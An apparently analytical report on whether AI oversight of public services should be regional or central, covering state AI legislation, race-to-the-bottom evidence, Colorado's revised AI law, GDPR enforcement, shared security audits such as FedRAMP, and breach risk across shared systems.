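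Laws on the most powerful general-purpose models have spread more visibly. A Massachusetts bill reproduces the text that California adopted, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, but most other states' bills add their own provisions. Karch counts such changes as an advantage of federalism, because later adopters can improve a policy or fit it to local conditions. These changes also make it harder to tell which version caused any improvement in results.

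AI laws have not followed party lines as closely as DellaVigna and Kim's findings might suggest. California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed similar laws (Tech Policy Press, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). The share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties was 32% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. The parties may find it unusually easy to agree on protecting children from chatbots, and a rule limiting how a welfare agency may score claimants could divide them more.

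It is hard to say what share of this legislation concerns governments' own use of AI. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the United States* lists the regulation of "public or private sector uses" among the main subjects of bills enacted between 2019 and 2024, which groups a benefits agency's use of AI with a bank's. Pham and colleagues also sort bills by subject rather than by who uses the system. About 8% of the bills they sorted concern law enforcement, often public agencies' use of face recognition. Another 19% concern education, but these include bills on teaching pupils about AI as well as bills on the systems schools use.

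Research on AI laws shows that topics, definitions and some passages of text spread between states. Because these studies count bills and match sentences, they cannot show whether the rules work, such as whether an impact assessment stopped an agency from buying a bad risk score or whether human review prevented wrongful decisions.

Legislators have also begun copying rules before those rules could produce results. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems in 2024 but postponed its start to the end of June 2026. Virginia's legislature passed a comparable bill in early 2025, but the governor vetoed it. New York's Senate passed a bill on Colorado's model and sent it to the other chamber in June 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The New York bill would also require independent audits of high-risk systems. In 2026 Virginia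 passed a more cautious law, which orders a study of whether independent organisations could check AI systems against agreed standards.

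## Do regions weaken their standards to compete?

Regions that watch each other may copy weak rules as well as good ones. In a race to the bottom, each region loosens its standards because others have loosened theirs, and all end up with weaker standards than they want. The idea comes from the study of taxes, welfare and pollution, and is a common argument for central rules.

### A game with two regions

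Suppose two regions, A and B, each choose between strict and lax oversight of AI, and a lax region can win business from a strict one. The table below shows invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second in each cell.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both stayed strict.

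A central minimum standard that rules out lax oversight leaves only the top left cell, so both regions get 3. The centre can achieve the same result with a fine of more than 1 for lax oversight or a grant of more than 1 for strict oversight. Either one makes strict oversight the better choice for a region, whether its neighbour is strict or lax.

The regions may even stay strict without the centre if they face the same choice every year. A region that turns lax gains 1 immediately, but if its neighbour responds by staying lax for good, it loses 2 in every later year. Staying strict is worthwhile if the region values each year's payoff at least a third as much as the previous year's. But each region has to notice when the other turns lax, which is difficult if being lax means skipping audits.

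The result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 that a lax region gets against a strict neighbour. If that payoff were only 2, two strict regions would have no reason to change, so a race to weaken standards requires that one region can gain at another's expense. Two lax regions could still be stuck, since neither would want to become strict alone, and a shared minimum standard would let them move together.

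### What could a region win?

Benefit claimants and pupils rarely move because of AI rules, and defendants can't choose which court scores them. Companies that sell AI to public agencies can move, but rules on an agency's own AI give them little reason to. A Texas company that sells Ohio a system for scoring benefit claims must meet Ohio's conditions even if it moves. Ohio might attract more bidders or get a lower price by loosening those conditions, but it probably wouldn't gain many jobs.

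Investment matters more when a region regulates AI companies in general. Even then, a company usually cannot escape a region's rules by moving its head office if it still sells there. Politicians may still fear that strict rules will hurt their region's reputation among investors.

Regions are more likely to weaken oversight of public services to save money than to compete. A region that drops its second reader saves a salary whether or not its neighbour does the same. If every region did this, standards would be low everywhere even without competition. A minimum standard would still help, but regions short of money might comply only on paper.

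Governments also tend to go easy on other public bodies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private bodies under American laws on clean air and safe drinking water. The public bodies broke the laws significantly more often and were less likely to be penalized.

Welfare offers one plausible motive for real competition. A risk score that flags many claims, and so makes people send in more documents, can work like a benefit cut. A region that fears attracting poor people from its neighbours might prefer such a score.

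### Welfare benefits in neighbouring states

Until 1996, American states set benefit levels in Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash programme they funded jointly with the federal government. Figlio, Kolpin and Reid (1998), in *Asymmetric Policy Interaction among Subnational Governments*, tested whether states followed each other's benefit changes between 1983 and 1994. They combined cash benefits and food stamps, adjusted for inflation, and gave more weight to states that more people had moved from.

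When other states cut benefits by $1, a state cut its own by about $1.02. When they raised benefits by $1, it raised its own by only 17 cents, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Controlling for the economy and politics changed these figures only slightly, to 92 and 13 cents. A race to the bottom would produce this pattern.

Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003), in *Reassessing the “Race to the Bottom” in State Welfare Policy*, found much weaker competition. They studied 48 states from 1961 to 1990 and estimated that a state cut its benefit by 6 cents immediately for each $1 cut by its neighbours, or 21 cents over five years. A fall in local retail wages had more than twice the immediate effect. A state's poverty rate did not rise significantly when its benefits outpaced its neighbours', so there was little sign that poor people were moving for higher benefits.

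Berry and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated competition because they ignored low-skill wages. Their own estimate of competition nearly doubled when they left wages out. But this omission cannot fully explain the disagreement, because one earlier study, by Figlio and colleagues, did control for wages in variety stores.

Inflation makes both sets of results harder to interpret. A state that leaves its payments unchanged while prices rise has cut their real value, even if it paid no attention to its neighbours. In Berry and colleagues' data, states reduced the dollar amount in only 112 of 1,440 yearly observations. Figlio and colleagues thought inflation was unlikely to explain the gap they found between responses to cuts and to increases, because the gap appeared only when neighbours' benefits changed by more than about $5 a month.

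Some states may have waited to raise benefits. *Inequality and Competition in State Redistributive Systems* cites Volden (2002), who argues that states want to raise benefits but hesitate to go first. Regions might compete over AI in a similar way, putting off a rule on human review instead of repealing one they already have.

### Pollution rules under a federal floor

Even when central government sets minimum standards, regions can weaken them through lax enforcement. In American pollution control, Congress passes the main laws on air, water and waste, but state officials do much of the enforcement. A state that wants to please industry can therefore inspect less often or impose fewer penalties without changing any written standard.

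Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced environmental laws from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the one-sided way that a race to the bottom predicts. In a companion paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), he explains that states also responded when doing so put them at a disadvantage. He found only modest evidence that states with small economies were more responsive.

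*Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods, 2006) found a race to the bottom in surface mining regulation. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was weaker. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, later examined mining and air pollution over 35 years and found the same pattern in both. The newer result deserves more weight because it covers a longer period and one of its authors had earlier found the opposite.

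A national minimum standard can shift competition between regions from rules to enforcement. A national law might require an officer to read every claim that a risk score flags, and a region could technically comply while giving officers only two minutes per file. To detect this, the centre would need data on how long officers spend on each file and how often they disagree with the score.

### Can competition be harmless, or even raise standards?

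The law professor Richard Revesz challenged the theory that competition drives states to set their standards too low in a 1992 article, *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition*. He compared states to firms in a market. A state that accepts more pollution to attract a factory gains jobs and tax revenue but also has to live with the dirty air, so it has reason to stop when the harm outweighs the gain. A state with weaker standards than its neighbour may simply have different priorities.

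Revesz also argued that a federal minimum standard does not end competition between states. If states cannot offer laxer pollution rules, they may offer lower taxes or weaker protection for workers instead, and the federal government would have to regulate those as well. A minimum standard for AI audits could likewise lead regions to compete harder with tax breaks for data centres.

Like Oates's theorem, Revesz's argument assumes that regional governments serve their residents, which is doubtful when those residents are benefit claimants or defendants. His point about substitution, that regions prevented from competing on standards will compete on something else, is harder to answer. But a government may reasonably prefer that regions compete on taxes rather than on how they treat claimants.

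The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that strict regions can raise standards elsewhere. His best-known case is California, which set tougher limits on car emissions than the federal government. Carmakers could not ignore such a large market, and once they had built cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Congress allowed other states to adopt California's standards and in 1990 brought national standards closer to them.

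Some international evidence also shows standards rising. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) examined environmental policy in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top.

The "California effect" should work best for safeguards that come with a product, such as test results that a provider prepares for one buyer and can reuse for others. But a rule that a teacher must review every grade takes work in each school, so Nevada schools don't get that safeguard by buying a product built for California.

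### Charter schools that choose their overseer

An organisation can sometimes pick a lenient regulator without moving. American charter schools are publicly funded but run independently, and each needs an authorizer, which approves it, supervises it and can close it. In some states a school can choose among several authorizers, which earn fees from the schools they supervise.

A school that faces closure may therefore look for a new authorizer. *Putting an End to Authorizer Shopping* (2019), from NACSA, the national association of authorizers, says some authorizers are willing to accept failing schools because of vague standards and fee income. How often this happens is uncertain. Education Week's *Education Funding Report Roundup* (2016) pointed out that the association's earlier research relied on news stories and interviews.

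Ohio let school districts, county service centres, nonprofit groups and, until 2005, the state authorize charter schools. *Charter School Authorizers and Student Achievement* (Zimmer, Gill and colleagues, 2012) compared pupils in schools under different kinds of authorizer between 2004 and 2008, matching pupils in the same grade by earlier test scores, sex and race. Pupils in schools with nonprofit authorizers made smaller gains in reading and mathematics, while the other three groups did not differ significantly from the rest.

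Weak schools may have gone to nonprofits because they expected less scrutiny, or nonprofits may have supervised their schools badly. Zimmer and colleagues could not separate these explanations. But their results barely changed when they left out schools that had switched authorizers, so late switching probably does not explain the gap. An official at Ohio's education department told them he had no evidence of schools seeking lax oversight.

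In 2015 Ohio set minimum standards for its charter school authorizers, which the state calls sponsors. The state now grades sponsors and can remove those that do badly, and a weak school needs state approval to switch sponsors. Churchill (2023), in *Reinventing Ohio’s Charter School Sector, 2015–2023*, reports that the number of sponsors fell from 66 to 19 and that 112 schools closed between 2016 and 2022. In 2016, charter pupils' yearly progress in mathematics was 0.124 standard deviations below that of similar district pupils, but by 2019 the two groups' progress was about equal.

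Churchill works for the Fordham Institute, which campaigned for the reform and has a sister foundation that sponsors schools. His account also has no comparison state, so other causes may explain part of the improvement. Still, the reform suggests that if AI providers may choose who tests their systems, somebody has to check the testers and stop a provider that fails one test from quietly trying another.

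### Ireland and the one-stop shop

European data protection law gives large companies a similar choice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment. Under this "one-stop shop", Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most major cases against Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok.

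Critics accuse Ireland of protecting companies its economy depends on. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. In several cases this led to much larger fines than Ireland had proposed.

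| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for targeted advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

The Irish commission replied that its critics were using the wrong measures. By its own figures, it had concluded 65% of the cross-border complaints it led between May 2018 and the end of 2021, many of them by settlement. It also said that cases against the largest companies are complex and must withstand appeals. By early 2025 it had imposed about €3.5 billion in fines, far more than any other EU authority.

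That total is less impressive than it looks, since about a third of it comes from the Meta fine that Ireland did not want to impose. But Ireland has also imposed heavy fines without pressure from other regulators. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, and none of them had objected to its draft decision.

Ireland's peers clearly found its early drafts too lenient, but the drafts do not prove that Ireland was competing for investment. Caution about appeals or a different reading of the law could have produced the same drafts. Most of the companies also did not choose Ireland for its data regulator, since they had settled there well before 2018, and low taxes were a major attraction at the time.

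The EU adopted a procedural reform in November 2025 that will apply from April 2027. It gives authorities 15 months to finish a normal cross-border investigation, plus up to 12 more for the most complex cases. It also requires the lead authority to share its view of the main issues early. The reform should reduce delay, but it keeps the one-stop shop.

The GDPR excludes public authorities from the one-stop shop. If a Portuguese benefits agency misuses claimants' data, the Portuguese authority handles the case, even if the agency's software comes from a company in Dublin. The AI Act also lets national authorities act against high-risk systems sold in their countries, except for systems reserved for the AI Office. A provider therefore has less to gain by basing itself in a country with a lenient regulator.

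### Colorado's AI law

Colorado is the clearest American case of a state loosening an AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state law of its kind. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required yearly impact assessments.

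The Act never took effect. The legislature moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, and in April the AI company xAI challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

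Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It drops the earlier act's duty of care and yearly assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

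Colorado's AI law no longer requires companies to prevent discriminatory outcomes. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore generous in arguing that the state has shifted its focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

Industry pressure is easy to document. Companies criticised the original Act from the start, and xAI's lawsuit threatened to overturn it. After the replacement passed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

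The federal government also pressed Colorado, threatening lawsuits and the loss of grants in President Trump's order of December 2025. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the replacement to this federal pressure and to the EU's decision in May 2026 to delay its own rules. The EU's decision can't have prompted the committee report that recommended the new law, because the report came first, although the EU had been discussing a delay since November 2025.

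The evidence of pressure from rival states is weaker. When Polis signed the original Act, he raised concerns about its effect on the technology industry and asked for a national approach instead of different rules in each state. He may therefore have seen Colorado as the strict region in the game, the one that gets 0. But no neighbouring state had loosened a similar law, and there is no good evidence that companies left Colorado because of the Act. The federal government's role does not fit the game either. In the game, the centre stops regions from becoming lax, but the federal government was pushing Colorado to loosen its rules.

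At the start of December 2026, neither the original Colorado AI Act nor its replacement was in force. The replacement was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

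Colorado's retreat is also weak evidence of how states oversee their own services. The new law covers decisions about education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), but the list of covered decisions does not determine who must comply. The 2024 Act defined a deployer as a person "doing business" in Colorado, which fits a company better than a benefits office, and its replacement is also part of the state's consumer protection law. The new law would probably cover a private company that decides who may enter a school, but it is doubtful that it would cover a county benefits agency. Colorado's 2022 face recognition law, by contrast, expressly named state and local agencies and required them to report on how they use the technology.

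## How much checking is duplicated, and is duplication always waste?

Two regions with identical standards can waste money if each pays for the same test of the same product. A company that sells one benefit-scoring system in 30 regions may have to supply the same documents and answer the same questions about its training data 30 times. Whether this repetition is wasteful depends on what the auditors check and whether they share their findings.

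### What an audit can establish once

Some facts about a product are the same at every agency that uses it. An auditor can look for security holes in the code, read the documentation and measure error rates on a standard set of claims, and the results hold for everyone who buys that version. Other facts vary by agency, such as who the claimants are, how good the records are, how high a score must be to trigger an investigation, and what staff do next. The AI Act makes a similar distinction by giving providers and deployers separate duties.

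An accurate product test can still mislead a region. Suppose a score flags 80% of incorrect claims and 10% of correct ones. In a region where 20% of claims are incorrect, it flags 240 of every 1,000 claims, and 160 of those are incorrect. In a region where only 5% are incorrect, it flags 135, of which 40 are incorrect. The share of flagged claims that are correct rises from a third to 70%, although the product's error rates are the same in both regions.

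In practice the error rates change too. Some of the best evidence comes from a model by Epic, a supplier of hospital software, that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, measuring how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Chance alone would give 50%. The result was 63%, while the developer had reported 76 to 83%. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) then compared nine hospitals in one network and found results from 55 to 73%. A hospital that relied on the developer's figure would have overestimated the model's accuracy.

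### The cost of 30 audits

A hypothetical full audit costs 100, with 70 spent on checking the product and 30 on checking its local use. If 30 regions each commission a full audit, they pay 3,000 in total. If they share one product audit and each check their own use, they pay 70 + 30 × 30, or 970.

Sharing the product audit saves its cost for every region but one, here 29 × 70 = 2,030. Even two regions would save 70. But if the product audit accounted for only 20 of the 100, 30 regions would save just 580, or 19% instead of 68%. The saving also shrinks if regions need long negotiations over what the shared audit should cover. The provider needs a new product audit whenever it substantially changes the model.

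### What four federal agencies asked of the states

The best measurements of duplicated checking come from computer security. American states receive sensitive data from several federal agencies, each of which sets security rules for the data and checks that states follow them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the rules of four such agencies in *Cybersecurity* (2020).

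GAO started from a federal catalogue of 1,682 security controls and selected the 616 that leave each agency to set a value, such as how many failed logins lock an account. It then counted the requirements where an agency's value differed from at least one other agency's.

| Agency | Requirements compared | Requirements with a different value | How long states must keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) | 281 | 139 (49%) | 10 years |
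| FBI, criminal justice data | 118 | 72 (61%) | 1 year |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | 220 | 131 (60%) | 7 years |
| Social Security Administration (SSA) | 61 | 48 (79%) | 3 years, preferably 7 |

Many of the values that GAO calls "conflicting" are compatible. For example, keeping logs for ten years satisfies all four agencies, as does locking an account after three failed logins. The main drawback of such differences is that a state must apply the strictest agency's requirement to all the agencies' data, unless it builds a separate system for each agency. One state told GAO that it had bought extra hardware and software to do that. The percentages would also be lower across the whole catalogue of controls, because GAO picked those on which agencies were most likely to differ.

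GAO also surveyed the chief information security officers of the states, territories and the District of Columbia, and 50 of 55 replied. At least 34 of the 46 who answered a question about burdens reported moderate to very great increases in time, staff hours and purchasing costs because the rules differed. Twenty-four states estimated that the four agencies carried out at least 188 assessments between 2016 and 2018, which cost the states $43.8 million to $67 million, or roughly $230,000 to $360,000 each. The agencies spent about $45 million over three fiscal years.

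These sums cover all the assessment work, useful or not, and GAO did not estimate how much was redundant. Some clearly was, since three state officers said that different agencies had interviewed them separately about the same password policies and network settings. But the IRS tried using other agencies' findings and gave up because they covered different systems, and the FBI requires states to keep criminal justice data separate from other data. Under federal guidance, an agency that wants to reuse an assessment should consider its age, whether the system runs in a different environment, and how sensitive the data are. An AI auditor would have to consider much the same things before relying on another region's test of a benefit score.

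By February 2026, GAO had closed 11 of its 12 recommendations as implemented and judged the last, addressed to CMS, partly complete. The FBI and SSA rewrote their rules and removed many of the differences. The IRS now checks whether it can use another agency's results instead of doing a full assessment. The agencies probably reduced the burden, but nobody has measured by how much. GAO judged the changes mainly by the agencies' written policies and has not published a new estimate of what assessments cost the states.

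### Reusing a security review

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has tried since 2011 to spare federal agencies from repeating each other's reviews of cloud services, which are software and computing provided over the internet. A provider hires an outside assessor to test the service against standard controls. FedRAMP then reviews the resulting file and certifies the service. An agency that wants to use the service reads the file, examines its own settings and data, and decides whether to accept the risk. By law, it should presume that the shared file is adequate, but it remains responsible for its own decision.

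The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, reported 590 certified services and 3,320 active agency authorizations in July 2026, an average of 5.6 per service (GSA, 2026). At the prices in the illustration, a service with the average number of authorizations would cost 238 to check instead of 560. Some services have hundreds of authorizations, while others have one or none. Services certified in about 2020 or earlier averaged 9.5, while newer ones averaged 3.4. Much of the saving therefore comes years after the first review. The figures are incomplete because agencies do not always report their decisions.

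The first review is expensive, but nobody knows exactly how much it costs. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) collected estimates from six agencies and 13 providers. These ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because the agencies and providers counted different things. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making companies report what they paid for assessments. It dropped the idea a month later after companies objected that the prices were private business information, according to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026). Some commenters also suggested that companies might falsify their figures.

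Under the older procedure, a new service also needed a sponsor, an agency willing to be the first to authorize it. The sponsor bore much of the cost while later users benefited, the same free-riding problem that discourages regions from running trials. FedRAMP (2025) quotes an industry group's complaint that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used. New services without a sponsor could not enter the market, and those with one faced a process of two to three years. A newer procedure, FedRAMP 20x, lets a provider get certified before any agency has authorized its service.

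Fifteen of the 24 agencies that GAO surveyed did not always use FedRAMP in 2019, and one used 90 cloud services that the programme had not authorized. In the 2024 report, nine agencies were still using unauthorized services.

### When everyone relies on the first approval

A shared review can also spread a mistake. In early 2020 the Justice Department approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, after an outside assessor had examined it. FedRAMP's own reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. ProPublica reports that the reviewers never received enough detail, even for the email component they had chosen to start with.

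Agencies could use Microsoft's GCC High while FedRAMP was reviewing it, and many did. In late 2024 an internal report described a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the service anyway, with a warning to buyers, largely because so much of the government already depended on it. Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had set no standard for the diagrams.

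ProPublica's evidence shows only that the reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure. The second review found the gap that the Justice Department had accepted, but by then refusal would have disrupted too many agencies. A second check of a benefit score would be similarly weak if 20 regions had already built their procedures around the score. The regions could avoid this by having only one or two of them use the score until the check was finished.

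Providers choose and pay their own assessors, which gives assessors a reason not to press too hard. According to a former reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had hired told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, stands by its official assessment, which recommended the service. FedRAMP has also complained of persistent shortcomings in assessors' documentation and testing accuracy.

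### States that share without a federal law

States have built a similar system. GovRAMP, formerly StateRAMP, is a nonprofit that verifies the security of cloud products for state and local governments. According to StateRAMP's *Authorized Product List*, a product must meet minimum requirements and pass an independent audit to get verified status. GovRAMP's *Participating Government Organizations* has 73 entries, including an Arizona school district and the office that administers Idaho's courts.

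Several states have made the programme part of their purchasing rules. Since July 2026, a company selling to Nevada's executive agencies can verify a product once and reuse the result with all of them, and federally approved products get a faster route, according to the Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026). Arizona had vetted more than 450 products through its own programme by September 2025 but is now moving to the shared one, according to the Arizona Department of Homeland Security's *Arizona Risk and Authorization Management Program (AZRAMP)*.

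In a GovRAMP press release (2026), officials from Massachusetts, Texas and New Hampshire credit the programme with reducing repeated assessments. Their statements are plausible but contain no figures, and an organisation that depends on its members' support has little reason to publish complaints. Still, states evidently can pool product checks voluntarily, which is useful because Congress cannot order state officials to do so. A state that joins also keeps control of its own contracts.

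In 2025, FedRAMP put ChatGPT on a list of AI services for priority review. Such a review is about protecting the government's data, so passing it does not establish that an AI system gives correct answers. A school district could buy an essay grader with an excellent security record and still find that it marks some pupils unfairly.

### What a second audit adds

If each audit has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that two independent audits both miss it is 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. A third independent audit raises that chance to 93.6%.

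Thirty separate audits would almost certainly find the flaw somewhere. But if the regions keep their results to themselves, each is protected only by its own audit, and on average 12 of the 30 will miss the flaw. A single shared audit also leaves an average of 12 regions unprotected, but there is a 40% chance that it leaves all 30 unprotected. A second shared audit lowers that chance to 16% and raises the total cost from 970 to 1,040, still about a third of the 3,000 for separate audits.

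Suppose one product in ten has a serious flaw and finding it prevents all the harm. The second audit then prevents harm from 2.4% of products, because out of every 100 flaws it finds 24 that would otherwise go unnoticed. At a price of 70, it is worth buying if the flaw would cause damage of more than about 2,900 across the 30 regions, which is slightly less than the cost of one full audit in each. A risk score that can stop people's income could easily do that much harm, while a tool that sorts incoming post probably could not.

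A second auditor adds less when it uses the same method as the first. Suppose the method can detect only 75% of flaws, and each auditor independently finds 80% of those. One auditor then finds 60% of all flaws and two find only 72%, and adding more auditors cannot raise the total above 75%. For example, if every auditor tests a benefit score on the same sample of past claims, none will notice a fault that affects only people missing from the sample.

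In a classic software engineering experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, then ran every version on a million test inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) reports that two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more than chance would predict if the failures were independent. In one respect the experiment understates the risk that separate auditors will miss the same faults, because auditors may train together, buy the same testing software and want work from the same providers.

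A second check can also make the first checker more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the study, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings repeated. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the repeat readings may account for only part of the effect. Regions could try something similar cheaply. In the illustration, repeating three of the 30 local checks would add 90 to the total cost.

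### Audits of AI systems

There is much less evidence on audits of AI itself, and some of the best comes from hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Several employers may rely on one audit of the same tool, but an employer that already uses the tool must have given the auditor data on its own applicants.

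*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough to be covered. The city's enforcement agency later reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that its auditors had reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The second review was worthwhile, even if some of the 17 turn out to be lawful.

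There are few reliable figures for the cost of checking. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it predicted that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500. It made this estimate before anyone had carried out such a check, and did not include the cost of testing by each school or benefits agency.

Automated testing should make product audits cheaper, because software can run thousands of invented claims or essays through a system and compare the results. So far the evidence from government is mostly about speed. GSA (2025) reported that FedRAMP's authorization times fell from over a year to about five weeks. Automation was only part of the reason, since FedRAMP also moved most of its staff to the backlog and stopped trying to eliminate all risk in its final review. Its automated procedure is still new, and FedRAMP (2026) did not announce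 the first full certification at the third of its four security levels until November 2026.

If automation does cut costs, the financial case for sharing audits weakens. Suppose the product audit in the illustration fell from 70 to 10 while local checks still cost 30. Separate audits would then cost 1,200 and a shared one 910, so sharing would save 290 instead of 2,030. A second product audit by a different method would add only 10. Local checks would make up 900 of the 910, because someone would still have to examine each agency's records and observe how its staff respond to scores.

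## Does central or regional oversight leave larger security gaps?

Regions that share an audit often share a supplier too, and sometimes a whole system. One system is easier to defend than 20, but a successful attack on it affects every region that uses it. Separate systems limit the damage, though some of the offices running them will have weak defences.

### Twenty systems or one

Suppose 20 regions each run their own benefit-scoring system, and each system has a 5% chance of a breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, at least one region has a breach in 64% of years (1 − 0.95²⁰), and an average of one region is affected each year. If a national agency replaces the 20 systems with a single, better-defended one whose yearly risk is 2%, the average falls to 0.4 regions a year, but any breach affects all 20 regions at once.

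Many regions are in between, because they run their own systems but buy them from the same provider. The middle row of the table is based on a 2% yearly chance of a breach at the provider that exposes every region, plus a 3% chance of a purely local breach in each.

| Arrangement | Years with at least one region breached | Average regions breached per year | Years with all 20 breached |
|---|---|---|---|
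| Separate systems, independent risks | 64% | 1.0 | Practically none |
| Separate systems from one provider | 47% | 1.0 | 2% |
| One shared system | 2% | 0.4 | 2% |

Regions that buy from the same supplier thus have as many breaches on average as fully separate regions, but the same chance of a national failure as regions with a shared system. Regional oversight does not lower that chance unless regions also choose different suppliers.

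If harm is proportional to the number of regions breached, the shared system is better whenever its yearly risk is below 5%. But harm may grow faster than the number of regions breached, because regions that all fail together cannot lend each other staff, and a thief can do more with a whole country's records. If harm grows with the square of the number of regions breached, the average yearly harm is 1.95 from independent systems and 8 from the shared one. The shared system would then be safer only if its yearly risk were below about 0.5%.

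Weak security in local offices can also endanger a central system. If staff in all 20 regions can open every record in a national register, a thief needs only one of their accounts to reach them all, and the register is exposed in 64% of years. Limiting each office to its own claimants' records would prevent most of this damage.

### Small offices and cheap attacks

Local bodies often have few resources for cybersecurity. In a 2023 survey by the Consortium for School Networking, an American association of school technology leaders, about two-thirds of school districts had no full-time cybersecurity employee. State governments are better staffed, but more than a third had no dedicated cybersecurity budget in a 2024 survey by Deloitte and the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats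 rise, report finds* (2026) lists unreliable funding and smaller jurisdictions' scarcer resources among state technology chiefs' main concerns.

Central rules do not close security gaps on their own. New South Wales sets security requirements for its public health service, but auditors who examined four local health districts found "systematic non-compliance", according to Cyber Daily's *Health check* (2026).

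Small offices may once have escaped attention because attacking them took effort and paid little, but AI is changing this. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is reassuring for a well-staffed national agency, but not for a school district with nobody to install updates. If cheaper attacks doubled each region's yearly risk to 10% in the example above, at least one of the 20 regions would suffer a breach in 88% of years.

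### Who pays for shared warnings?

Regions can keep separate systems and still share information about attacks. American governments have done this through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a nonprofit service. When one member meets a new threat, MS-ISAC alerts the others. More than 18,500 public bodies once used the service for free, according to the National Association of Counties article *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

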